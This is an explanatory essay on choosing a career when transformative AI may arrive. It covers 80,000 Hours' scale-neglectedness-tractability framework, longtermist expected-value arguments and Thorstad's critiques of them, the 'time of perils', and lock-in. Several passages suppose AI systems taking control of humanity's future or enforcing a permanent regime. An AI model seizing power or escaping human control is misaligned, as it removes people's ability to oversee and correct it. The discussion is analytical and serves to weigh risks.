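# Choosing a career and setting priorities when transformative AI may shape the long-term future

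## Why would transformative AI matter for choosing a career?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or more, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Some researchers, philosophers and career advisers expect it within years or decades, and think its effects could last as long as civilisation does. That expectation matters for decisions people already face about what to work on, whether to train first or start at once, how ambitious to be, and how many hours to work. Much of the writing on those decisions comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. A large part of it comes from 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit in that movement.

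Somebody who works 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years works 80,000 hours, which is where the organisation 80,000 Hours gets its name. The *Introduction* to its career guide describes those hours as the biggest resource that anyone without a large inheritance has for contributing to the world. If thinking about their career could make someone 1% more useful, up to 800 hours of it would be worthwhile. The gain could be much larger. Members of the public guess that the best charities are about 50% better at saving lives than the average one, while experts in global health estimate that they are around 100 times better. This evidence comes from health programmes, where researchers can count deaths, and it is a leap to assume that jobs differ by as much. Still, even a fivefold difference between two jobs would outweigh any difference in diligence, since nobody can work five times as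 many hours as a colleague.

### What the main terms mean

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. By its more concrete tests, AI would qualify if it could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. It would also qualify if it could do everything that human scientists do in developing another technology that transforms the world. AI could meet these tests without being conscious or having human abilities that the change does not require.

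In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people took the phrase to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution" of popular discussion, which is usually a much smaller change than Open Philanthropy means. To correct this, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and showed that they changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. An AI assistant that saved every office worker an hour a day would be a great commercial success but would fall well short of a change on that scale.

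A person's AI timelines are a probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. 80,000 Hours' *Is now the time to do something about AI?* (2016) cited Muehlhauser, who gave a 70% chance that human-level AI, a related milestone, would arrive between 10 and 120 years later. A student with a view like that has to take seriously that the change could come before they turn 35 or after they die. Forecasts have since moved earlier but remain spread out.

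Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, thinks one useful date to forecast is when AI research will be automated, meaning that AI systems can develop better AI without human researchers. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that each AI company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers on existing chips, which would multiply the research workforce about a thousandfold. Limited computing power would slow those researchers somewhat, but the research group Forethought still considers it plausible that five years of progress would fit into one. Someone who planned to enter the field in four years might arrive after others had made the main decisions.

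Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defines the strong form as the claim that what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future. A longtermist deciding whether to fund work against pandemics would count both the living people it would protect and everyone who could live in the next million years if no pandemic ends humanity first. People can care about transformative AI without being longtermists, because a disaster in the 2030s would harm people who are alive now, but the very large numbers in the debate do depend on longtermism.

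Those numbers usually concern existential risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that could either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing well. Bostrom also includes futures in which humanity survives but never gets much further, for instance because a stable world regime blocks technological change. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) gives two examples involving AI: humanity could lose control over its future to highly intelligent AI systems, or a small group could use such systems to take and keep unprecedented power over everybody else.

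Most of these writers use expected value to compare a small chance of preventing something like that with a sure but modest benefit. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add the results. A vaccine project with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving none has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a delivery of bed nets that is certain to save 100.

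Direct work acts on a problem now, such as when an official drafts a rule on the testing of AI models. Career capital is whatever raises a person's later impact, such as skills, credentials, contacts, savings and reputation. The official built career capital when she learned how legislation passes, and drafting the rule may build more by improving her skills and her reputation with her superiors.

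### How to compare one problem with another

The usual method for choosing a problem has three factors. Coefficient Giving devised it, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with researchers at the University of Oxford. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the factors have these meanings:

- Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem.
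- Neglectedness depends on how many people or dollars already go towards solving it; the fewer, the more neglected.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of those resources would solve.

With suitable units, the three multiply together to give the quantity that a person choosing a career wants to know:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

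80,000 Hours compares problems by estimating how much one more person working on each would achieve. In an invented example, solving a problem would cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, 1,000 people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 1% of it. One more person increases the workforce by 0.1% and so solves about 0.001% of the problem, which lowers the risk of extinction by about one in a million. If 10,000 people already worked on it and nothing else changed, one more person would achieve a tenth as much. 80,000 Hours advises against putting weight on the absolute figures and uses the method for rough comparisons, on a scale where two extra points mean a tenfold difference.

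Each factor can change a ranking based on the others. Cancer causes about 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, but cancer's larger scale alone does not make it the better problem to work on. Almost two thirds of ill health results from ageing, and few institutes study the causes of ageing, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about. Individuals applying the method also consider a fourth factor, personal fit, which can matter a lot. 80,000 Hours holds that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

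Neglectedness counts in a problem's favour because of diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so the hundredth researcher on a problem has better opportunities left than the ten-thousandth. The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight with too little justification, and 80,000 Hours concedes that returns might increase at a very small scale. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrowly defined problems will tend to rank above broad ones. For example, "malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" simply because malaria is one of the most promising parts of global health.

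Neglectedness has changed more than any other factor for AI. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding for research on the risks at well under $10 million a year. A decade later, Qureshi counted a few thousand people working on the most important challenges. Funding and headcount are not quite the same measure, but on 80,000 Hours' scoring table the difference is at least two points. An extra person would therefore now contribute a tenth or less of what one did in 2016, unless scale or tractability has risen enough to compensate.

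Tractability is even harder to score. The table runs from 0.01% of the problem solved to 100%, with no row for making the problem worse. That gap matters here because Todd warns in 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* that it is extremely hard to know whether work on AI risk helps or harms.

### How the question arose

Effective altruism initially focused on poverty and health. In November 2009, the philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young. Its members pledge part of their income to effective charities. MacAskill and Todd started what became 80,000 Hours in 2011, after a lecture at which five of about 30 listeners decided to change their plans completely. A prominent idea in those years was "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job in finance or technology and donating much of the salary. According to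 the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, the movement's main organisations began to play this down around 2015, because billionaire donors had arrived and people able to do the work had become scarcer than money to pay them.

AI came up in the same period. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and in December 2015 Elon Musk and the start-up investor Y Combinator announced OpenAI as a billion-dollar project. In January 2016 80,000 Hours wrote that AI safety now lacked people more than funds, and invited anyone who wanted to focus their career on it to get in touch. It compared the situation to hearing that there was a 10% chance of aliens landing within 20 years. Two months later a program built by the company DeepMind beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. That May, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or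 more and said that Open Philanthropy would make the risks a major priority.

Todd now calls this episode a "mini call to action" and told 80,000 Hours that he almost wishes he had followed it more himself. He thought that building the effective altruism movement suited him better, and that its members could always switch to whichever problem turned out to matter most. He says those who did go into AI are now often senior figures in the nonprofits, research teams and governments that deal with it. He gives no count, and it would be easy to forget people who tried the field and left. But if his impression is right, the advice worked because those who followed it had about ten years to rise, which they could not have been sure of in 2016.

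Todd's book *80,000 Hours* came out in May 2026, a year after the organisation of the same name made AI its main focus. The organisation announced the book as still a general guide to satisfying and useful work, which discusses AI where relevant. Some people joked that Todd should have called it "8,000 Hours", which is four years at 2,000 working hours a year, roughly the time left on the shortest forecasts. A milder version, "20,000 Hours", allows ten years. Todd replies that a short and crucial period makes it more important than ever to think about how to use the years.

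### A graduate with two offers

Suppose Anna is 22 and about to finish her first degree. She wants to work on how governments handle AI, and she has two offers: a place on a two-year master's course in public policy, and an entry-level job in a government office that deals with technology. The master's would take about 4,000 working hours. That is only 5% of an 80,000-hour career, a small share to spend on better skills and contacts for the rest of her working life, but it is half of an 8,000-hour career.

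The EA Forum's *Career capital* gives the rule of thumb that the value of career capital is roughly proportional to the length of career that remains. After the course, Anna would have 38 years to use her degree, or two if only the next four years count, so by that rule the degree is worth 19 times as much in the long case. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* gives timing less weight, advising that even the decision to take a doctorate in machine learning does not depend much on a person's AI timelines. Anna's two options, preparing and acting, also overlap, since Todd lists entry-level policy jobs among the ways to build career capital.

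Anna's decision raises three questions that are easy to confuse: how much is at stake in the arrival of transformative AI, how much effort that warrants from one person, and how a decision made this year connects with outcomes that may be centuries away. Anna could agree that the whole future of humanity is at risk and still doubt that a junior official's memo on testing rules will affect it. She could be sure that the memo matters and still think she owes the cause only a normal working week. She could also come to care less about the far future and take the same job, because she wants the next ten years to go well for people she knows.

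## How large are the stakes?

Anna's estimate of the stakes depends on what she counts. She could count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, who might die or lose their freedom if transformative AI goes badly. She could add all the later generations who would never exist if humanity died out. Or she could suppose that humanity survives, and compare how good its future will be with how good it could have been. The three measures give very different figures, and a person can accept one without the others.

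Bostrom quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes, which are peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If only the living count, and not later generations, the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as the step from that war to extinction. Parfit thought the second step was very much worse, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago.

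### What follows from present lives alone

The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, based on estimates of what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. At that value, MacAskill (2026) calculates in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to take 0.1 percentage points off the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. He does not expect anybody to spend that much. Still, there is a case for governments to do far more than they do now, whatever one's view of the far future.

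The comparison with other good causes is closer. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) take $4,000 as the cost of saving a life with bed nets against malaria. For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. They apply this reduction to future lives, but it can also be applied to people alive today. If the catastrophe would kall all 8 billion of them, the spending would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, about three times the cost per life saved with bed nets. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the bottom of the range they report from expert judgement, the cost falls to $1,250 per life.

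These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions. Nobody has measured how much spending $1 billion changes the risk, an AI takeover might not kill everyone, and bed nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. But someone who gives no weight to the distant future could still reasonably rank AI among the best problems to work on. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad, a persistent critic of longtermist calculations, accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be so cost-effective that their benefits to people alive today justify them. He writes that his arguments do little to challenge those efforts, but he disputes the claim that such work is worth thousands or millions of times more than anything else.

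### The argument from astronomical value

That claim rests on four premises:

1. A good life has value, two similar lives have twice as much, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person would have existed anyway.
2. The expected number of future lives is enormous.
3. People today can change the probability that those lives take place, or go well.
4. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.

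If all four premises hold, a very small reduction in existential risk can outweigh nearly any other good. Bostrom says he adopts the first premise as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories, without trying to settle whether those theories are right.

Bostrom then gives a calculation that others have repeated ever since. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, and 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, so reducing existential risk by that much is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom considers this conservative because it leaves out other planets and minds that run on computers. Including them raises his estimate to 10⁵² future lives. He draws from this a rule of thumb called maxipok: when acting for humanity as a whole, maximise the probability of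 an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Greaves and MacAskill put more work into the second premise. The expected number of future people depends heavily on the largest possible populations. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it, but a 1% chance of a much bigger and longer-lasting civilisation can multiply it by a hundred. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ lives, but they also run the argument with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, which is equivalent to 10 billion lives per century for a million years.

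For the third premise, Greaves and MacAskill look for what they call persistent states, meaning conditions that would last extremely long once the world had entered them. Extinction is one, and rule by a superintelligent AI system could be another. If people can now change the odds of entering a better state rather than a worse one, the effect does not fade. They estimate what $100 would buy in three areas:

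| Use of $100 | Lives gained if 10²⁴ are expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from superintelligent AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The same $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives in the near term. On the most cautious estimate, spending it on asteroids or pandemics saves fewer lives than that, and only spending it on AI saves more, by a factor of 4,000. But Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on cost-effectiveness for AI. The AI figure rests on expert opinion and a guess about what money can achieve, whereas the asteroid figures rest on surveys of the sky.

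### The Simple Model

Bostrom's sum gives anyone who survives the present danger the whole billion years that follow. The Simple Model drops that assumption. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits it to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and draws out what it implies. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing has value after extinction. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

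v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The probability of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings this century's value, v, and the future that follows it, v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

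fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Even removing the risk altogether is worth only v, one century of human life. When the risk is higher, removing the same fraction of it raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future after surviving is proportionally shorter.

If risk reduction is measured in percentage points instead, the same reduction is worth less in a more dangerous world. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% removes a tenth of it and is worth 0.1v, while cutting it from 2% to zero removes all of it and is worth v. Many people who work on existential risk believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad's main point is that the first belief counts against the second.

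A tenth of v is still a great deal, since v is all the value in the lives of some 8 billion people over a century, but it is far smaller than Bostrom's figures. If the risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this century brings five centuries' worth of value on average, so counting all later generations makes the stakes only about five times as large as counting the people alive now.

Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions to see whether reducing risk could again have astronomical value. First, later centuries may be better or more populous. If the hundredth century is worth a hundred times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v; if it is worth ten thousand times as much, the cut is worth 4.5v. At a risk of 0.2%, the same two assumptions give 50v and nearly 50,000v, so growth makes cutting risk more valuable mostly for people who already think the world is fairly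 safe. Second, one act could lower the risk in every future century. Permanently cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth five ninths of v.

Endless exponential growth in value could make the sum infinite. With a 20% risk per century, growth of 25% per century would be enough. *High risk, low reward* rejects such growth as implausible, because income per person rising at 2.1% a year would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

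### Errors in the published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) uses similar reasoning to recalculate figures that longtermists have published. One of Thorstad's objections is that longtermists treat risk over the whole future as if it were risk that people can reduce today, and the main example is Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in every one of ten million centuries, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad's blog series based on the paper, says that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false but is badly misleading, because it makes an enormous fall in risk sound tiny. If the risk is a constant 20% per century and the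 population is the one Bostrom assumes, surviving this century adds about 5 billion lives, so cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 50 lives.

The gap between 50 and a hundred million comes from an unstated assumption in Bostrom's calculation. The hundred million would be right if the danger ended soon and humanity then lasted a billion years. Someone unsure about this can instead give the long future a small probability. The EA Forum's *Paper summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's article assigns a 0.1% chance to humanity lasting a billion years with at least 10 billion lives per century. That is enough for 10¹⁴ expected lives, but it requires taking seriously a future in which the risk per century is below one in a million.

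Thorstad also objects that estimates for one danger leave out all the others. Humanity may survive the threat of an engineered pandemic but soon perish in some other way. He reworks a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered $250 billion of spending that reduced the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumes that the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

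Thorstad's last objection is that longtermists tend to estimate future population from how many people a planet or galaxy could hold, rather than from how many children people will have, as demographers do. Worldwide fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and many rich countries have been well below two for decades. According to one projection he cites, if fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, or two to four times the number alive now, even if nothing kills humanity off.

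For anyone who expects transformative AI, that projection is the weakest part of Thorstad's case, because it extends trends from a world in which only humans have children and do the work. He accepts that digital minds could follow different rules, and that populations programmed to value expansion might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. He leaves readers to decide what to make of this. If such populations did expand, more of the future's value would lie in beings whose capacity for welfare is uncertain.

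### Could the danger be temporary?

The Simple Model's results all depend on the risk staying the same. Many people who think the risk is high now also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period the "time of perils", when a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself and either perishes or learns to control that power and becomes safe.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it. Surviving this century then brings v plus a safe future worth 999v, or 1,000v in total. Cutting this century's risk by two percentage points is therefore worth 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v. That is 200 times the 0.1v it was worth when the risk stayed at 20% in every century, and the only change is the assumption about later centuries.

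If the danger lasts for N centuries, the gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (value of the safe future)

The left-hand part covers the perilous centuries and is always smaller than v. The right-hand part multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries and by what lies beyond them. For the cut from 20% to 18%, the results are:

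| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The stakes are very large only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards very great. *High risk, low reward* illustrates this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If that lasts for a weekend and a long life probably follows, it makes sense to give up a lot to survive it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

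Thorstad thinks that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect a short period of danger followed by great safety. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but say little about how. Thorstad considers political unity as one possible reason. If a government responsible for 5% of the world's people became responsible for all of them, human survival would become at most twenty times as important to it, but in the example above the risk has to fall by a factor of 200.

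The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more developed argument. He argues that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety, and existential risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. *High risk, low reward* ranks this among the best arguments on the subject but points out that Aschenbrenner ties the risk to consumption, whereas the dangers from AI and engineered diseases grow with technology. His results also assume that society allocates its resources in the best way, although every country has a reason to let others pay for global safety. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth can also send them towards it.

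Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000. Settling other planets would help against natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligent system that had taken over the Earth.

For people choosing careers around AI, the most important reply is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this only in a footnote and sets it aside as too big for the paper. Greaves and MacAskill describe how such an authority could last, since a ruling superintelligence could monitor all of society, would not age, and could copy itself as easily as people now copy software. If such a system arrives within decades, the time of perils is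 also short, which puts humanity near the top of the table.

I would not call this reply decisive, and neither would a careful defender.

The same technology could also create dangers faster than anyone can control them. Thorstad observes that if powerful technology makes the present risky, still more powerful technology should make the future riskier. But the reply shows that a person can reject all the older arguments for a time of perils and still give the idea some weight.

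Even a small chance that the dangerous period is short can greatly raise the expected value of reducing risk. In a comment on Thorstad's blog series, one reader puts at least 5% on a short dangerous period, which space settlement or a lock-in brought about by AI might end. If a two-point cut in risk has a 5% chance of being worth 20v and a 95% chance of being worth 0.1v, its average value is about 1.1v, eleven times the figure for constant risk. The reader supposes a later risk of one in a million per century. If that follows a single dangerous century, the same cut is worth 20,000v, and a 5% chance of that is worth 1,000v. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the lowest later risk that one considers plausible.

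Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a Rethink Priorities report, shows how much the estimated value of reducing risk depends on the assumptions. He works in years instead of centuries and considers an action that cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level for five years. If risk and value stay constant, the action is worth about four hours of the whole world's life in 2023. If we are in a "time of perils", where risk is high now but later falls, it is worth about three days, and a second dangerous period later on lowers that by only half a day. If value also grows with the cube of time, as it might while humanity spread through space, the same action is worth more than 50,000 years.

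### The quality of a future that survives

An authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also keep a bad society in place for as long as civilisation lasts. That possibility leads to the third measure. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is in the same range of priority as making sure that it survives. He approximates the expected value of the future as

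S × F

where S, for "Surviving", is the probability of avoiding a future of almost no value this century, and F, for "Flourishing", is how good the future will be if humanity does survive, as a share of the best that is feasible.

To illustrate, he sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which are close to his own views. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

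MacAskill sets F low because he thinks that a society like today's without its worst faults could be wonderful to live in and still be worth only a small fraction of what is possible, perhaps because it treated digital minds badly or wasted the resources beyond the solar system. Someone who thinks that a free and prosperous civilisation would achieve half of what is feasible should set F at 50%, which lowers the ratio from 36 to 4 when S is 80%. MacAskill gives a range for the ratio of 1.9 to 9,801, so readers can conclude little from the calculation without a view about what is valuable.

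He also argues that the worlds most at risk of catastrophe may be those with less valuable futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F then averages 10%. But someone who prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened has a 95% chance of living in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth, on average, only 1.9% of the best one. Work on survival is then worth about a fifth of what the 10% average suggests.

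MacAskill guesses that work on Flourishing is also 10 to 100 times more neglected, since most people want to avoid dying and few worry about how a distant civilisation will use other stars. The useful work he suggests includes preventing small groups from seizing power with AI, giving AI systems good values that they can reflect on, and settling the rights of digital beings. He thinks tractability is the weakest part of the case. A single company can fund research on controlling AI or stockpile protective equipment, but many governments would have to agree on rules for space or digital rights. Such work could take years to produce results, and superintelligent AI may arrive first.

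The Simple Model applies to this argument too. MacAskill assumes that the chance of surviving later centuries is the same whatever people do now, so it cancels out when he compares the two kinds of work. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the future would be short, so both kinds of work would lose most of their value.

### Doubts about the ethics and the odds

Some philosophers reject the first premise of the argument from astronomical value. They hold a view called neutrality, on which adding happy people to the world does not in itself make the world better, though making existing people happier does. On this view, extinction would still be terrible for the 8 billion people who died, and it would end their projects and cultures, but the absence of 10¹⁶ future people would not add to the loss.

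Unlike many others, the objection from neutrality works however large the numbers are. Thorstad mentions one published estimate that saving a future life costs fourteen cents. At that price, someone who counted a future person at only a thousandth of a present one would pay $140 for the equivalent of a present life, far less than it costs to save a life with bed nets. People who object because they discount the future or dislike risk therefore also need Thorstad's corrections to the arithmetic.

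Neutrality about creating new people weakens the case for improving the quality of the future less than it weakens the case for preventing extinction. Greaves and MacAskill note that an AI takeover, or a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, could leave a vast population in existence. Someone who sees no value in creating those people can still care whether they suffer. A strict version of neutrality has trouble supporting this concern, though, because almost any large change in history also changes which people are born, so few of them would have existed either way. Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case holds under several different views in population ethics.

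The other doubt is about tiny probabilities. In Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, a 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² expected lives, more than enough to outweigh everything that might happen on Earth. Critics call it fanaticism to base decisions on such remote possibilities. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this objection, so they also use the estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, which excludes space settlement and digital minds.

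That answers the worry about remote futures, but not the worry that one person can do very little. On their figures for AI, $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and $100 by one in a trillion. Someone who ignores all probabilities below one in a million should therefore support the billion-dollar programme but refuse each of the ten million $100 donations that would pay for it. Most people do not reason that way about voting, where a single ballot almost never decides the result, and it is hard to see why they should do so here.

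Ignoring small probabilities creates a problem even for someone acting alone. Thornley cites work by Nicholas Beckstead and Teruji Thomas on this paradox. Almost anyone who could take an action certain to save a thousand people would swap it for one that is very slightly less likely to work but would save a thousand times as many. After enough such swaps, they would have only a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number. To avoid that, they must at some point turn down a thousandfold gain because of a barely noticeable drop in the odds.

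## Can work done now still matter in the far future?

All these calculations assume that something done this decade can still make a difference thousands or millions of years later. Everyday experience suggests otherwise. If Anna's office adopts a rule this year, a later government will probably amend or repeal it, and in a few centuries the state itself may no longer exist. The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the effects of an act become trivial over time, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to the furthest ripples on a pond.

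Greaves rejects this picture in *Cluelessness*. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them, and anyone they hold up, then reach every later point on their way home at a slightly different time. If one of these people conceives a child that day, a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child grows up, and everything that child does depends on someone having stopped to help. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000.

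Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, defends a version of Moore's view. If nature involves real chance, an act only shifts the odds of various futures. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't make it more likely to be on top after a fair shuffle, and many generations of chance events could likewise erase an act's effect on the odds. The stop at the kerb would then leave the probability of, say, a genocide next century almost unchanged. But this argument depends on whether nature does involve real chance, which physics has not settled.

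Whoever is right, nobody could plan a career around effects like these. Anna needs lasting effects whose direction she can predict. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill sets three conditions. The effect must be one that could easily not have happened, it must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it must change how good we should expect the future to be. Helping the old lady may well meet the first two but fails the third.

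### What could last

Preventing human extinction looks like the clearest way for work done now to matter in the far future, because extinction is permanent, though MacAskill thinks its value also depends on whether another civilisation would replace ours. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. That leaves about a 25% chance that it would stay empty. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth about a quarter of what the usual calculations suggest.

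AI takeover is even less a choice between a civilisation and nothing, since the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks this outcome would be bad for the far future has already judged one lasting civilisation to be worse than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that judgement but refuse to compare, for example, a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

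Those comparisons matter only if such differences last, which makes lock-in relevant. MacAskill borrows a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was really uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. On this definition, the winner of a war could lock in part of the future even if its system of government kept changing.

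Until now, rulers have failed to lock in the future they want because they die, cannot control what their successors value and cannot build institutions that stay loyal to them. AI as capable as humans could remove all three limits. A dominant government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, give it control of robot police and soldiers, and store copies in several places. The government could periodically reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Leaders might also live indefinitely, or design the next generation to agree with them.

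A government could gain permanent control in stages, without planning for it at the start. If it were secure for ten years, it could use that time to become secure for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means that the decisive moment could come well before the technology for permanent control exists. Early rules and institutions could matter for the same reason. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted for over two centuries. If the United States leads in AI and builds those values into the institutions that follow, the values could last far longer than the founders could have ensured.

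MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, a shorter version of the argument, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, will begin within ten years. These are his own estimates, and no institution has ever proved permanent in the way he describes. He replies that the future could be unpredictable now and still settle later, as a roulette ball does.

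A critic objects in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* that narrowing the range of possible futures need not make the remaining ones better. If people stop dying, for example, old tyrants could keep power, but people who live for centuries might also learn from their mistakes and become much wiser. The objection has force for anyone choosing a job. Even if Anna knows that the 2030s could settle a great deal, she still has to know which outcomes to work toward.

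Shaping the character of AI systems is a newer way to try to affect the far future. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that a handful of people at a few companies decide how these systems behave, though the systems may end up advising heads of state and running armies. He sees high stakes both in rare cases, such as how a system responds to someone trying to seize power or to an instruction to train its own successor, and in everyday use, where small effects on how millions of people reason and reflect could add up. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, summarises the longer-term hope as setting a precedent that may carry over into the character of superintelligent systems. This is the least certain part, because companies replace their models often, and a trait chosen this year will last only if later designers, or the models themselves, pass it on. MacAskill expects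 most of the benefit to come sooner, through the effect of AI character on problems such as the concentration of power.

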